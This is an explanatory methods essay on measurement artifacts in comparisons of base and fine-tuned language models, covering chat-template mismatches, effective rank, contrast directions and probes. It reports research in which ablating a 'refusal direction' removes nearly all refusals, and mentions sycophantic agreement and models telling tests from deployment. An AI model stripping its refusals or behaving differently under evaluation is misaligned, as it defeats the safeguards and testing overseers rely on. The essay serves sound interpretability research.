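# Measurement artifacts in studies of how fine-tuning changes language model internals

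## What is compared before and after fine-tuning, and how a measurement can mislead

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests, which produces a tuned model. To find out what post-training changed inside the network, researchers often compare the two models' weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or their activations, which are the numbers the network computes for each input. The difference they measure depends on the training, but also on how they wrote the prompts and which tool they used to read the activations. A difference caused by the measurement method rather than the training under study is a measurement artifact.

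### Base models, tuned models and the training in between

The effect of fine-tuning on behaviour is easy to see. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two models the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned from the same model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

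Developers fine-tune a pretrained model by several methods, usually in sequence. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the objective of pretraining, next-token prediction, but trains the model on example conversations. A chat template, a fixed set of markers and special tokens, shows where each speaker's turn begins and ends.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison without a reward model. Its loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer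 relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model's probabilities. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), bases the reward on a check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct.

Researchers disagree about how deeply fine-tuning changes a model, which is one reason they measure the change. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and post-training mostly teaches it a format and a style. If that were right, one might expect the internals to change little. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong, and points to base models that learn long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning and then score higher on a suite of reasoning tests. Both sides can cite the size of the internal change as evidence, so an error in measuring it matters to the debate.

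Most comparisons use pairs that a company has already published. Llama-3.1-8B and its tuned sibling, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, turn up again and again. Nobody has to pay for a training run, and the two versions line up part by part. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), a study of why models agree with a user's wrong answer, relies on this: the pair share an architecture and a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), so a given layer or attention head in one model has an exact counterpart in the other. Tuning also starts from the base model's weights, so the coordinates of the internal vectors keep roughly the same meaning, and it makes sense to subtract one model's vector from the other's. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, depends on the same fact when joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another with no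 translation step in between. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at some point in training.)

### The quantities involved

A language model keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them. The running sum is called the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, it has 4,096 entries per position and passes through 32 layers. A position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, and the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position after the final layer. h(x) denotes the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and position when the input is x. Studies of fine-tuning often use two different subtractions of these vectors.

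The activation difference compares two models on one input:

δ(x) = h_tuned(x) − h_base(x)

The contrast direction compares two classes of input within one model:

r = (mean of h(x) over class A) − (mean of h(x) over class B)

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes a "refusal direction" in this second way from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and a "truthfulness direction" from true and false statements. The formula returns a vector even if the classes don't differ in any interesting way. Laubrock therefore also splits the texts of a single class into random halves and subtracts one half's mean from the other's, fifty times, to see how directions with no content behave.

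A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from an activation. It multiplies each entry of h(x) by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h(x) + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers normally fit w and b to labelled examples, though Du and colleagues use the truthfulness direction as w. With several checkpoints, researchers can either fit the probe once and apply it unchanged (a frozen probe) or fit a new one at each checkpoint. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tried both on a task in which the model must recall which job belongs to which name. During post-training, the frozen probe's accuracy changed differently from the refitted probe's.

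To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The vectors a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and they point in nearly the same direction. Replacing b with (40, 30), which is ten times as long, leaves the cosine at 0.96. Replacing it with (−4, 3), which is at a right angle to a, gives a cosine of 0. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is weak agreement but very unlikely to arise by chance. Real activations are concentrated in far fewer directions than the space allows, so unrelated vectors from a model can easily have a higher cosine than random ones.

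Singular value decomposition (SVD) describes a whole set of changes at once. Collect the activation differences for n prompts and set them side by side as the columns of a matrix M. SVD finds the direction that captures the most of these columns, measured by squared length, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction comes with a singular value σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and the square of that value is the direction's share of the total, often called its energy. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that together hold 95% of the energy:

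effective rank = smallest k such that σ₁² + … + σₖ² ≥ 0.95 × (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Suppose the singular values are 10, 5, 3 and 1. Their squares are 100, 25, 9 and 1, which sum to 135. The first direction accounts for 74% of that sum, the first two for 93%, and the first three for 99%, so the effective rank is 3. If the first value rises from 10 to 30 and the others stay the same, the first direction alone accounts for 96% and the effective rank drops to 1, although the three smaller changes are still there.

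Fine-tuning tends to shift the activations for every prompt by a similar amount in a similar direction. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) compared the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version on 200 harmful requests, given to both models in the same format. The effective rank of the differences, meaning the number of directions that held 95% of the energy, averaged 12 out of 4,096 across layers. Subtracting the average difference across prompts, which removes the shift common to all of them, raised the figure to about 78. The same step raised it from 17 to 76 for Gemma-2-9B and from 16 to 80 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Both sets of figures are valid, but a reader who sees only "effective rank 12" cannot tell whether the common shift was counted as part of the change.

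### Two questions that get mixed up

A study of what fine-tuning did to a model can measure the size of the change or its direction. Size covers the length of the change and its spread, meaning the number of directions it occupies. Effective rank measures only spread, so multiplying every singular value in the example by ten leaves the rank at 3. Cosine similarity does not depend on length. A paper can therefore report a low rank and a high cosine without showing whether the change was large.

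Du and colleagues fitted a truthfulness probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations, and it classified statements about cities with 81% accuracy on that same base model. Applied unchanged to the Instruct model's activations, it reached 96%, slightly better than a probe fitted on the Instruct model itself. The direction evidently survived the tuning, but something else changed, because the same direction now separates true from false statements much better. The two classes may have moved further apart along it, or each may have become less spread out. All the activations may also have shifted together to a position where the threshold separates the classes better, since the probe formula in the paper has no separate constant b to absorb such a shift. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

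A correction that fixes the estimate of rank may not fix the estimate of direction. Nakamura found that matching the input format alone lowered the rank, but the strongest direction in the matrix stayed about as far from the refusal direction as before. Recovering the refusal direction required a second subtraction, of the average change on harmless prompts.

### Four sources of one number

It helps to think of any measured difference as a sum:

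measured difference = effect of training + effect of input format + effect of the reading tool + noise

A measured difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version can come from training, input format, the measurement method, or noise. Most readers assume it comes from training. In one example of a training effect, Du and colleagues found that removing the Instruct model's own refusal direction from its activations cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. Input format causes a difference when the tuned model reads a prompt inside its chat template and the base model reads the bare text, a mismatch that inflated Nakamura's effective ranks by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. The measurement method can also change the result. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) fine-tuned a small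 model and found that the change in its weights had 97% of full rank by a method that counts directions, but was 4.5 times more concentrated than random numbers by a method that gives the strongest direction the most weight. Noise is the part of a difference that would appear without meaningful training. For example, the effective rank of a model's weights barely changes in post-training, and it also barely changed when Altaf instead added a random change of the same size.

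The plus signs are a convenience. Two of the terms, training and format, can be written out exactly, and doing so exposes a difficulty. Suppose the tuned model reads the chat format and the base model reads plain text. Then

h_tuned(chat) − h_base(plain) = [h_tuned(chat) − h_base(chat)] + [h_base(chat) − h_base(plain)]

and it is equally true that

h_tuned(chat) − h_base(plain) = [h_tuned(plain) − h_base(plain)] + [h_tuned(chat) − h_tuned(plain)]

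The first bracket in each line compares the two models on identical input, so either can reasonably be called "the effect of training". The two brackets are equal only if the template shifts both models' activations by the same amount, and there is little reason to expect that when only one model was trained on it. Nakamura uses the first version and gives both models the chat format. Laubrock uses the second, gives both the same plain prompt, and marks every comparison across formats as confounded. Either choice removes the mismatch in input format, but the two may give different numbers, so a claim about "the effect of training" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of input.

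Researchers also can't simply subtract the reading tool's effect from a measurement, because they always need some tool to measure an activation's rank or truthfulness. They can instead apply a second tool, or test the first on a case where the answer is already known.

### What a released pair cannot show

Even if measured without error, a difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would reflect everything Meta did between the two, though papers sometimes treat it as the effect of RLHF. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes this process mainly for the largest model in the family. Meta ran six rounds of post-training, each with SFT followed by DPO, and collected new data in every round. It used a reward model to pick the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers as SFT examples. It tried PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm usually associated with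 RLHF, but preferred DPO, which needed less computing and did better on tests of instruction following. At each stage it also averaged the weights of models from different experiments, so no single training run leads from the base model to the released one. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), which compares base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 on forecasting problems, notes that its comparison combines the effects of RLHF with those of broader post-training.

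Some developers release checkpoints from intermediate stages of fine-tuning. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) started from Llama 3.1 base models and released checkpoints after SFT, then DPO, and finally RLVR. The OLMo 2 models, also from the Allen Institute, come with similar checkpoints. Researchers can subtract each checkpoint from the next, after checking that the later one was trained from the earlier one.

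*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) followed a Tülu model built on Llama-3.1-8B and measured how many dimensions its final-layer activations occupy, using an entropy-based effective rank instead of the 95% rule. The rank rose through SFT and DPO, then fell through RLVR. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would show the net change but miss the rise and fall. Laubrock studied OLMo 2 7B and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 8B, and found that post-training made their answers worse at telling human-written German texts from AI-written ones. This change appeared during SFT.

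That finding shouldn't be stretched into a rule that SFT does the work. *Beyond Surface Alignment* supplies a counterexample within a single family.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of continuations a model treats as plausible at each step, and finds that post-training shrinks it. In the 7B version of OLMo 2, SFT cut the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5% on a story-writing task. In the 13B version, DPO cut it more than SFT did, by 25.6% compared with 14.9%.

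Comparing training stages can also mislead when the later model does not descend from the earlier one. Du and colleagues compare Llama-3.1-8B with its Instruct version and with a model that has had only SFT. The SFT-only model is the Tülu SFT checkpoint, which the Allen Institute trained on its own data, and Meta's Instruct model does not descend from it. Removing the SFT model's refusal direction from the Instruct model's activations lowered refusals of harmful requests to 36%, while removing the Instruct model's own direction lowered them to 1%. That gap could come from the preference training that followed SFT, but it could just as well come from differences between Meta's and the Allen Institute's instruction data.

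The effects of individual training choices are hard to separate in a staged release, because each stage changes the objective, the data and the amount of training together, and starts from the model the previous stage produced. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the 7B Olmo 3 models in detail. In the line built for explicit reasoning, SFT used about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, DPO used about 200,000 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts. A difference between the SFT and DPO checkpoints is therefore specific to that DPO run, its answer pairs and the SFT before it. Six of the family's 13 checkpoints partly avoid this problem because they come from reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, with no SFT or DPO first.

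To attribute a change to one cause, researchers have to train the model more than once and vary only one thing. Laubrock did this with the OLMo 2 7B base model, using the same 20,000 conversations in every run and varying only a small set of added examples. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether a news text was human or AI-written was enough to improve the model's answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries. On chat messages, the same examples turned the answers the wrong way round.

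## Giving both models the same input: chat templates

People normally run a tuned model with its chat template and a base model on bare text. Comparing the two this way mixes the effect of the template with the effect of training.

### Why the two models usually get different inputs

Different models' chat templates use different control tokens, the special tokens that mark turns. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation compares two chat models fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct uses a pair of tags around each user message, while Zephyr-7B puts a role marker before each turn. According to the documentation, these models would perform drastically worse with the wrong control tokens. This is a good reason to use a tuned model's own template when studying its refusals.

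By the same reasoning, researchers give base models running text, because that is what these models learned from. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, which documents Alibaba's Qwen models, describes the base versions as models that "do not know the predefined chat template".

Qwen's chat template turns the request "How do locks work?" into a marker that opens a turn, the word "user", a line break, the request, a marker that closes the turn and, usually, the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Many studies read the activation at the last token of the prompt. In raw text that token is the end of the request, here the question mark. Under the template it is a formatting token, the same one for every prompt in the study. If one model gets raw text and the other gets the template, subtracting their activations compares the models at different tokens. Some templates also insert a default system message,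 a general instruction before the user's turn. Qwen stopped doing this with Qwen3, so with an older Qwen model the two inputs can differ by a whole sentence.

### Four cells instead of two

The remedy is to run both models on both formats, which gives four measurements. Suppose a researcher reduces each activation to one number, say its extent along some direction, and gets these invented values:

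| | Raw text | Chat template | Effect of the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Tuned model | 1.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Effect of training | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The usual comparison takes the tuned model with its template and the base model on raw text, and finds a difference of 4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0. The full table splits that into three parts:

3.0 = 0.6 (training, on raw text) + 1.5 (template, in the base model) + 0.9 (interaction)

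The interaction is the extra effect that the template has in the tuned model, 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9. It exists only because of training, but it appears only when the template is present. Researchers who care about the tuned model as people actually use it will want to count the interaction, which puts the effect of training at 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. Those who want to know how training changed the processing of ordinary text will report 0.6. Either way, half of the original 3.0 is the template's effect on a model that had no post-training.

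Comparing only the base model on raw text with the tuned model on templated text gives a difference of 3.0, but doesn't separate the effect of the template from the effect of fine-tuning. Running the tuned model on raw text as well splits the 3.0 into a difference of 0.6 between the two models on raw text and a change of 2.4 when the tuned model is given the template. It is still unknown how much of the 2.4 would also appear in the base model.

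### Nakamura's four matrices

Nakamura applied this design to whole activation vectors in three pairs of models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their instruction-tuned versions. The inputs were 200 harmful requests, on subjects such as cybercrime, weapons and fraud, and 200 benign factual questions. Both models read the prompts in both formats. For the template cells, the base model's tokenizer received the tuned model's template, so the two models saw identical tokens. At every layer Nakamura recorded the residual stream at the last prompt token. Each harmful request then supplies one column in each of four matrices:

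- Naive: tuned model with template, minus base model on raw text.
- Template-matched: tuned model with template, minus base model with template.
- Within-tuned: tuned model with template, minus the same tuned model on raw text.
- Difference-in-differences: the template-matched column, minus the average template-matched column for the benign questions.

In the invented example, the naive value is 3.0, the template-matched value is 1.5 and the within-tuned value is 2.4. The example has no value for the difference-in-differences matrix, which needs a second set of inputs. This matrix subtracts the shift on benign questions, on the assumption that this shift is unrelated to harmfulness.

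Nakamura reports the effective rank mostly as a fraction of the model's width. Multiplied out and averaged over layers, the fractions come to roughly these numbers of directions:

| | Naive | Template-matched | Within-tuned | Difference-in-differences | Template-matched, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 12 | 54 | 41 | 78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34 | 17 | 60 | 43 | 76 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34 | 16 | 40 | 59 | 80 |

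The paper's main result is that matching the template cut the rank by a factor of 3.9 for Llama, 2.0 for Gemma and 2.2 for Qwen. The mismatch probably inflated the rank because a change of format alone spreads the activations over many directions. The within-tuned matrix compares a model with itself, so training contributes nothing to it, yet its rank is higher than the naive matrix's in all three families. I suspect the last token causes much of this spread, since raw prompts end in different words and templated prompts all end the same way, but the paper does not test that.

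The template-matched ranks depend somewhat on the number of prompts. At a middle layer of Llama, the rank was 9 with 50 prompts, 16 with 100 and 17 with 200. For each layer, Nakamura also drew 200 new sets of 200 from the same prompts, with repeats allowed. The ranks from these draws were close to one another but mostly lower than the rank for the original set. They averaged about 22 at one Gemma layer, where the original rank was 27, and 36 at layer 24 of Qwen, where it was 49. Nakamura attributes the gap to the repeats, which leave only about 63% as many distinct prompts in each draw. Ranks also differ widely between the layers averaged in the table. Qwen's rank, for example, was 5 at layer 13 and 49 at layer 24.

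The naive difference gives a higher rank, which means the change occupies more directions, so it understates how concentrated the change is. The paper's first recommendation mistakenly states that the naive difference "over-states concentration" by a factor of two to four, but the rest of the paper is correct on this point.

### Why the same shifts have a rank of 12, 41 or 78

The table fits poorly with the idea that the naive ranks are inflated. The difference-in-differences matrix is better controlled, yet its rank is close to the naive rank for Llama and well above it for Gemma and Qwen (59 versus 34 for Qwen).

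The explanation is that the last three kinds of correction (template matching, centring and difference-in-differences) start from the same set of activation differences. They differ only in which constant vector comes off every column. Let δᵢ be the template-matched difference for harmful prompt i, let m be the average of these over all n harmful prompts, and let v be the vector to subtract. Then the total energy is

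Σ |δᵢ − v|² = Σ |δᵢ − m|² + n |m − v|²

The first term on the right is the variation from prompt to prompt and does not depend on v. The second term comes from a shift that all the prompts share and lies along a single direction. The template-matched matrix has v = 0, so it keeps the whole shared shift. Centring sets v = m and removes all of it. The difference-in-differences matrix sets v to the average shift on benign prompts, which removes the part that harmful and benign prompts have in common.

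An invented matrix shows how strongly this affects the rank. The variation between prompts is spread evenly over 100 directions, with one unit of energy in each, so 95 directions hold 95% of the energy and the rank is 95. Adding a shared shift of 900 units, at right angles to all of these directions, brings the total to 1,000. The shift and 50 of the other directions then hold 950 units, so the rank is 51. With a shared shift of 1,900 units, the shift alone holds 95% of the energy and the rank is 1, although the variation between prompts is the same in all three cases.

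Nakamura's ranks follow this pattern in every family. They are lowest with the whole shared shift (12, 17, 16), higher with part of it (41, 43, 59), and highest with none (78, 76, 80). It also fits that when Nakamura lowered the threshold from 95% of the energy to 80%, the template-matched rank in a band of middle layers fell to 1 for Llama and Gemma and to about 1.2 for Qwen. So a rank of 12 mostly reflects a shared shift that is large relative to the variation around it. Whether that means "training makes a low-dimensional change" depends on whether the shared shift is part of what the researcher wants to explain.

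The drop from 46 to 12 is harder to interpret. The naive matrix uses different base activations, so its prompt-to-prompt variation may be wider. Or the variation may have a similar spread in both matrices, with the shared shift making up a smaller share of the naive one. Centred ranks for both matrices would help to separate these cases, but the paper gives one only for the template-matched matrix. The centred figures also need care, because 200 columns can fill at most 199 directions after centring, and Nakamura varied the number of prompts only for the uncentred matrix.

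A low rank is also not special to safety training. Nakamura built matrices on Llama and Gemma for concepts unrelated to harm, English versus French and questions versus statements. These needed 31 to 37 directions, while the harmful requests needed 12 for Llama and 17 for Gemma. The change on harmful requests is more concentrated, by a factor of 2.7 for Llama and 1.9 for Gemma, but all of these ranks are very small compared with the models' width of about 4,000. With matched templates, the ranks for benign questions were also low, at about 24 for Llama, 34 for Gemma and 18 for Qwen, and Qwen's 18 is hardly different from its 16 on harmful requests. Nakamura likewise does not treat the rank as a signature of safety training.

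### How much of the match with the refusal direction is built in

The paper's other main result concerns the refusal direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a direction whose removal from the activations stops the model from refusing harmful requests. This is the tuned model's contrast direction between harmful and harmless prompts. Nakamura computed it for each family and measured its cosine with the strongest direction of each matrix, again averaged over layers.

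| | Naive | Template-matched | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Matching the template made almost no difference. Subtracting the benign shift greatly raised the cosine, though Qwen's stayed moderate, reaching 0.80 at its best single layer. Nakamura describes this as recovering the refusal direction.

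Some of that recovery is arithmetic. Write T for the tuned model's mean activation and B for the base model's, both under the template. The average column of the difference-in-differences matrix is

(T_harmful − B_harmful) − (T_benign − B_benign)

and the same four terms in another order are

(T_harmful − T_benign) − (B_harmful − B_benign) = r_tuned − r_base

The first bracket, r_tuned, is the refusal direction itself, so the matrix's average column includes the target of the comparison as one of its terms. The matrix's strongest direction will tend to lie near that average column when the average is large compared with the variation around it.

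The result is still informative, because r_base can be any vector. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests while chat models refused 90%, and that the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and of a small Qwen 1.5 model used the same refusal direction. So r_base is not zero, and a long r_base pointing in another direction could make the difference point well away from r_tuned.

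The cosine between r_tuned and the difference r_tuned − r_base doesn't show whether training strengthened an existing direction or created a new one. Let r_tuned be (4, 0). If r_base is (1, 0), training strengthened a direction the base model already had, the difference is (3, 0), and the cosine is 1. If r_base is zero, training created the direction, and the cosine is also 1. If r_base is (0, 4), which is as long as r_tuned and at a right angle to it, the difference is (4, −4) and the cosine is still 0.71, not far from Llama's 0.77. The cosine can therefore be fairly high even when the base model separates harmful from benign prompts along an unrelated direction.

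Nakamura also computed the refusal direction from the same two prompt sets as the matrix, so any quirk of those 400 prompts affects both sides of the comparison. Computing the refusal direction on prompts that were not used to build the matrix, and also reporting the length of r_base and its cosine with r_tuned, would be a stricter test. Nakamura's ablation experiments, which remove directions and count the remaining refusals, do not depend on this algebra.

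The difference-in-differences step is still worth doing after template matching. The cosine before this step is 0.18 to 0.39, which shows that the strongest direction of a template-matched matrix is mostly a shift that harmful and benign prompts share. A researcher would be wrong to label that direction "safety", and template matching alone would not reveal the error.

### Which format is neutral

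Nakamura gives both models the template, but most base models never learned it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that chat-formatted prompts made one small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, produce gibberish, so the researchers used raw prompts for the base model instead. If the template disrupts a base model that much, the model's activations under it are a poor baseline. Subtracting them from the tuned model's activations would count the disruption as an effect of training.

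A chat format can also change a base model's behaviour without confusing it. A comment under *Base LLMs refuse too* describes a test on Pythia 12B, a base model. With only "User:" and "Assistant:" before the two turns, the model refused 13% of harmful requests. When an opening sentence about a helpful and polite assistant was added, it refused all of them, although many of the refusals were clumsy. The layout used ordinary words and no control tokens, so the base model could read it. The format produced refusals that a researcher making a naive comparison would attribute to post-training.

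*LLM DNA* (2025) recommends raw text as the fairer common interface. It builds a compact numerical signature of each model from its responses and uses the signatures to predict which models are related. Dropping the chat template for instruction-tuned models improved the accuracy of those predictions by 1 to 3%. The template is mostly a nuisance for that task, but it would be strange to leave it out of a study of refusal or assistant-like behaviour, because developers trained the behaviour on templated input. Raw text is also unlike the input a tuned model normally receives, as Hugging Face's warning about wrong markers implies.

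*Steering grids* suggests, but does not test, a third option, which is to show the base model a few worked examples in an instruction-following format so that it picks up the format from context. This would help the base model, but the examples add a lot to the input, and the tuned model would need them too.

I don't think any of these formats is neutral, so the practical response is to measure how much the choice matters. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, did this while testing whether base or tuned models better predict what people do in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. They used 120 pairs of models and about 10,000 human decisions, and ran all four combinations of model and format. A model wins a game family when its predicted probabilities correlate better with the human choices than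 those of the other model in its pair.

When each model got its usual format, base models won 213 comparisons and tuned models won 22, a ratio of 9.7 to 1 (91% of comparisons). The ratio was 5.0 to 1 (83%) when both got plain text and 5.3 to 1 (84%) when both got the template. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the weights and not the prompt format. That seems right for the direction of the effect, which is the same in both matched formats, but the mismatch roughly doubled the ratio. The count also leaves out pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted answers, so when a format badly disrupts a base model's answers, the pair can be excluded instead of counted as a loss for the base model.

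*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) found something similar on a smaller scale with Qwen2.5. The paper tests how well a model's preferences agree with a reference ordering, and by what margin. Instruction-tuned models agreed better than base models at every size, both in plain text and with the chat template, but the margins of the 3B and 7B tuned models were much larger with the template. A paper that reports only which model is ahead can probably rely on one matched format, but a paper that also reports by how much needs more than one.

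### Two studies that controlled part of the format

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, the study of why models agree with a user's wrong answer, compared Llama-3.1-8B with its Instruct version one attention head at a time. An attention head moves information between token positions, and the model has 1,024 of them. The researchers ran a question alone, then with a wrong opinion inserted. They copied one head's output from the first run into the second and measured how much of the model's original preference for the right answer returned, on a scale from 0 to 1. This identified a group of early heads that carry the user's opinion. For the late heads, which retrieve the answer, they replaced the version containing an opinion with one that had two answer labels swapped.

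*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* used the sentence "I believe the answer is (B)" in its main experiments. A base model has no settled convention about who "I" is, so the paper replaced this sentence with the flat assertion "The answer is (B)." for both the base and the tuned model. However, the tuned model kept its chat template while the base model ran on plain text, so the inputs still differed in format.

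Late heads had almost the same effects in the two models. Regressing the tuned model's effects on the base model's gave a slope of 1.01, and the ten strongest late heads averaged 0.118 in one model and 0.117 in the other. For the early heads, the slope was 1.33, and the ten strongest averaged 0.116 in the tuned model and 0.051 in the base model. The researchers conclude that post-training leaves answer retrieval unchanged and amplifies the components that carry an opinion.

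The late heads are a partial control, because they should have moved too if the template simply scaled up everything in the tuned model. The template could still affect the early heads specifically, because it marks which words come from the user, and these heads respond to a user's opinion. That leaves some doubt about the 1.33, which one extra run of the tuned model on plain text would reduce. The comparison of 0.116 with 0.051 is more doubtful, because the researchers chose those ten heads for being the strongest in the tuned model, which favours heads whose scores happened to come out high there. The slope over all early heads does not have this problem, and it shows a much smaller increase.

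The other study, *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026), used three of the four cells. It prompted eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, from 1 to 9 billion parameters, to talk about themselves. In each condition, eight models answered each of ten prompts ten times, giving 800 answers. A language model judged whether each answer contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just an AI", and whether it contained a claim to an inner life, such as "I feel".

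| Share of answers with | Base, raw text | Tuned, raw text | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| a disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| a claim of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Disclaimers rise by 41 points between base models on raw text and tuned models with the template. Training accounts for 24 of those points, measured on raw text, and the template adds the other 17. For claims of experience, the format mismatch reverses the sign of the effect. The same comparison shows these claims falling from 5.5% to 1%, but on raw text the tuned models made them almost three times as often as the base models.

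Maczan also averaged each pair's middle-layer activations in each condition into one point, drew a line from the base model without the template to the tuned model with it, and located the tuned model without the template along that line. It fell between the two in all eight pairs, on average 38% of the way from the base model. By this measure, most of the distance that a naive comparison would attribute to training appears only when the template is present. The study did not include the base model with the template, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 62% is an effect the template has on any model and how much is a response to the template that the tuned model learned in training. Maczan treats the figure as supporting evidence only, because the line captures every difference between the conditions, not just those related to self-description.

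Maczan also computed a direction for disclaimers in three of the tuned models and added it to their activations while they ran without the template. In Llama, this raised the disclaimer rate from 33% to 53%, close to the 52% measured with the template and no added vector. In Gemma, it raised the rate from 52% to 75%, the same rate as with the template. For this one behaviour, the template had about the same effect as adding a constant vector. The control result was less clear in Qwen, where a random vector of the same length lowered the disclaimer rate by 25 points for reasons Maczan could not explain.

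### What to run and what to report

A study that compares a base and a tuned model should run both models on raw text and on templated text, and report all four values along with the differences of interest. Readers can then compute the effect of training on raw text, the effect under the template and the interaction. Studies that measure effective rank should also report, for each matrix, the rank after centring and the size of the shared shift, because a single effective rank is ambiguous without them. A study that claims to have found a direction should also include a control set of inputs and the base model's own contrast direction.

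The exact tokens are worth checking first. Some model families ship base checkpoints with a chat template, although Nakamura writes that the base checkpoint has none. The sample code on Qwen's page for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three base models in Nakamura's study, applies a chat template through the base model's own tokenizer, though the text below it advises against using base models for conversation. *DUET* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, also prints the template that comes with the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Yet Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish on chat-formatted prompts in the *Steering grids* experiments, so a template in the tokenizer's files is not evidence that the model learned to use it.

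Nakamura's template-matched results avoid this problem because both models received the tuned model's template. A script that formats the prompt with each model's own tokenizer may produce two different texts, for instance with different system messages, and still look like a matched comparison. Hugging Face also warns that templates normally include the special token that opens a sequence, so a tokenizer that adds its own afterwards will duplicate it. Printing the token sequence of one prompt in each of the four cells takes a minute and catches both mistakes. The two template sequences should be identical, and so should the two raw ones.

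## Choosing the test wording and the tokens to read

Matching the chat template gives both models the same tokens, but researchers still choose the wording of the prompts and the token at which they read the activation. A contrast direction depends on both choices, and readers usually can't infer either one from the score a paper reports for it.

### The wording inside a contrast direction

Nakamura's refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests with benign ones. Researchers can also use the same items in both classes and change only the scaffold, the fixed wording around each item. This design suits studies of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers can present each item as part of a test in one scaffold and as coming from an ordinary user in the other.

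Let h(s, i) be the activation when scaffold s surrounds item i. It can be split into four parts:

h(s, i) = c + S(s) + I(i) + G(s, i)

Here c is common to all prompts, S(s) is what the scaffold adds whatever the item, I(i) is what the item adds whatever the scaffold, and G(s, i) is the remainder, specific to the combination. Averaging over the same items under scaffolds A and B and subtracting gives

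r = S(A) − S(B) + mean of [G(A, i) − G(B, i)]

The item term cancels. Adding items makes the last term less noisy but doesn't change S(A) − S(B), which includes every difference between the two texts. Being tested is one of those differences, but so are length, tone, and words like "supervisor" and "user".

### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much the wording of the framing matters. Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary deployment, and crossed them to get 36 pairs. The task text inside the framings was byte-for-byte identical. For each model and pair, Noël computed a direction and scored it on 400 separate items labeled "testing" or "deployment".

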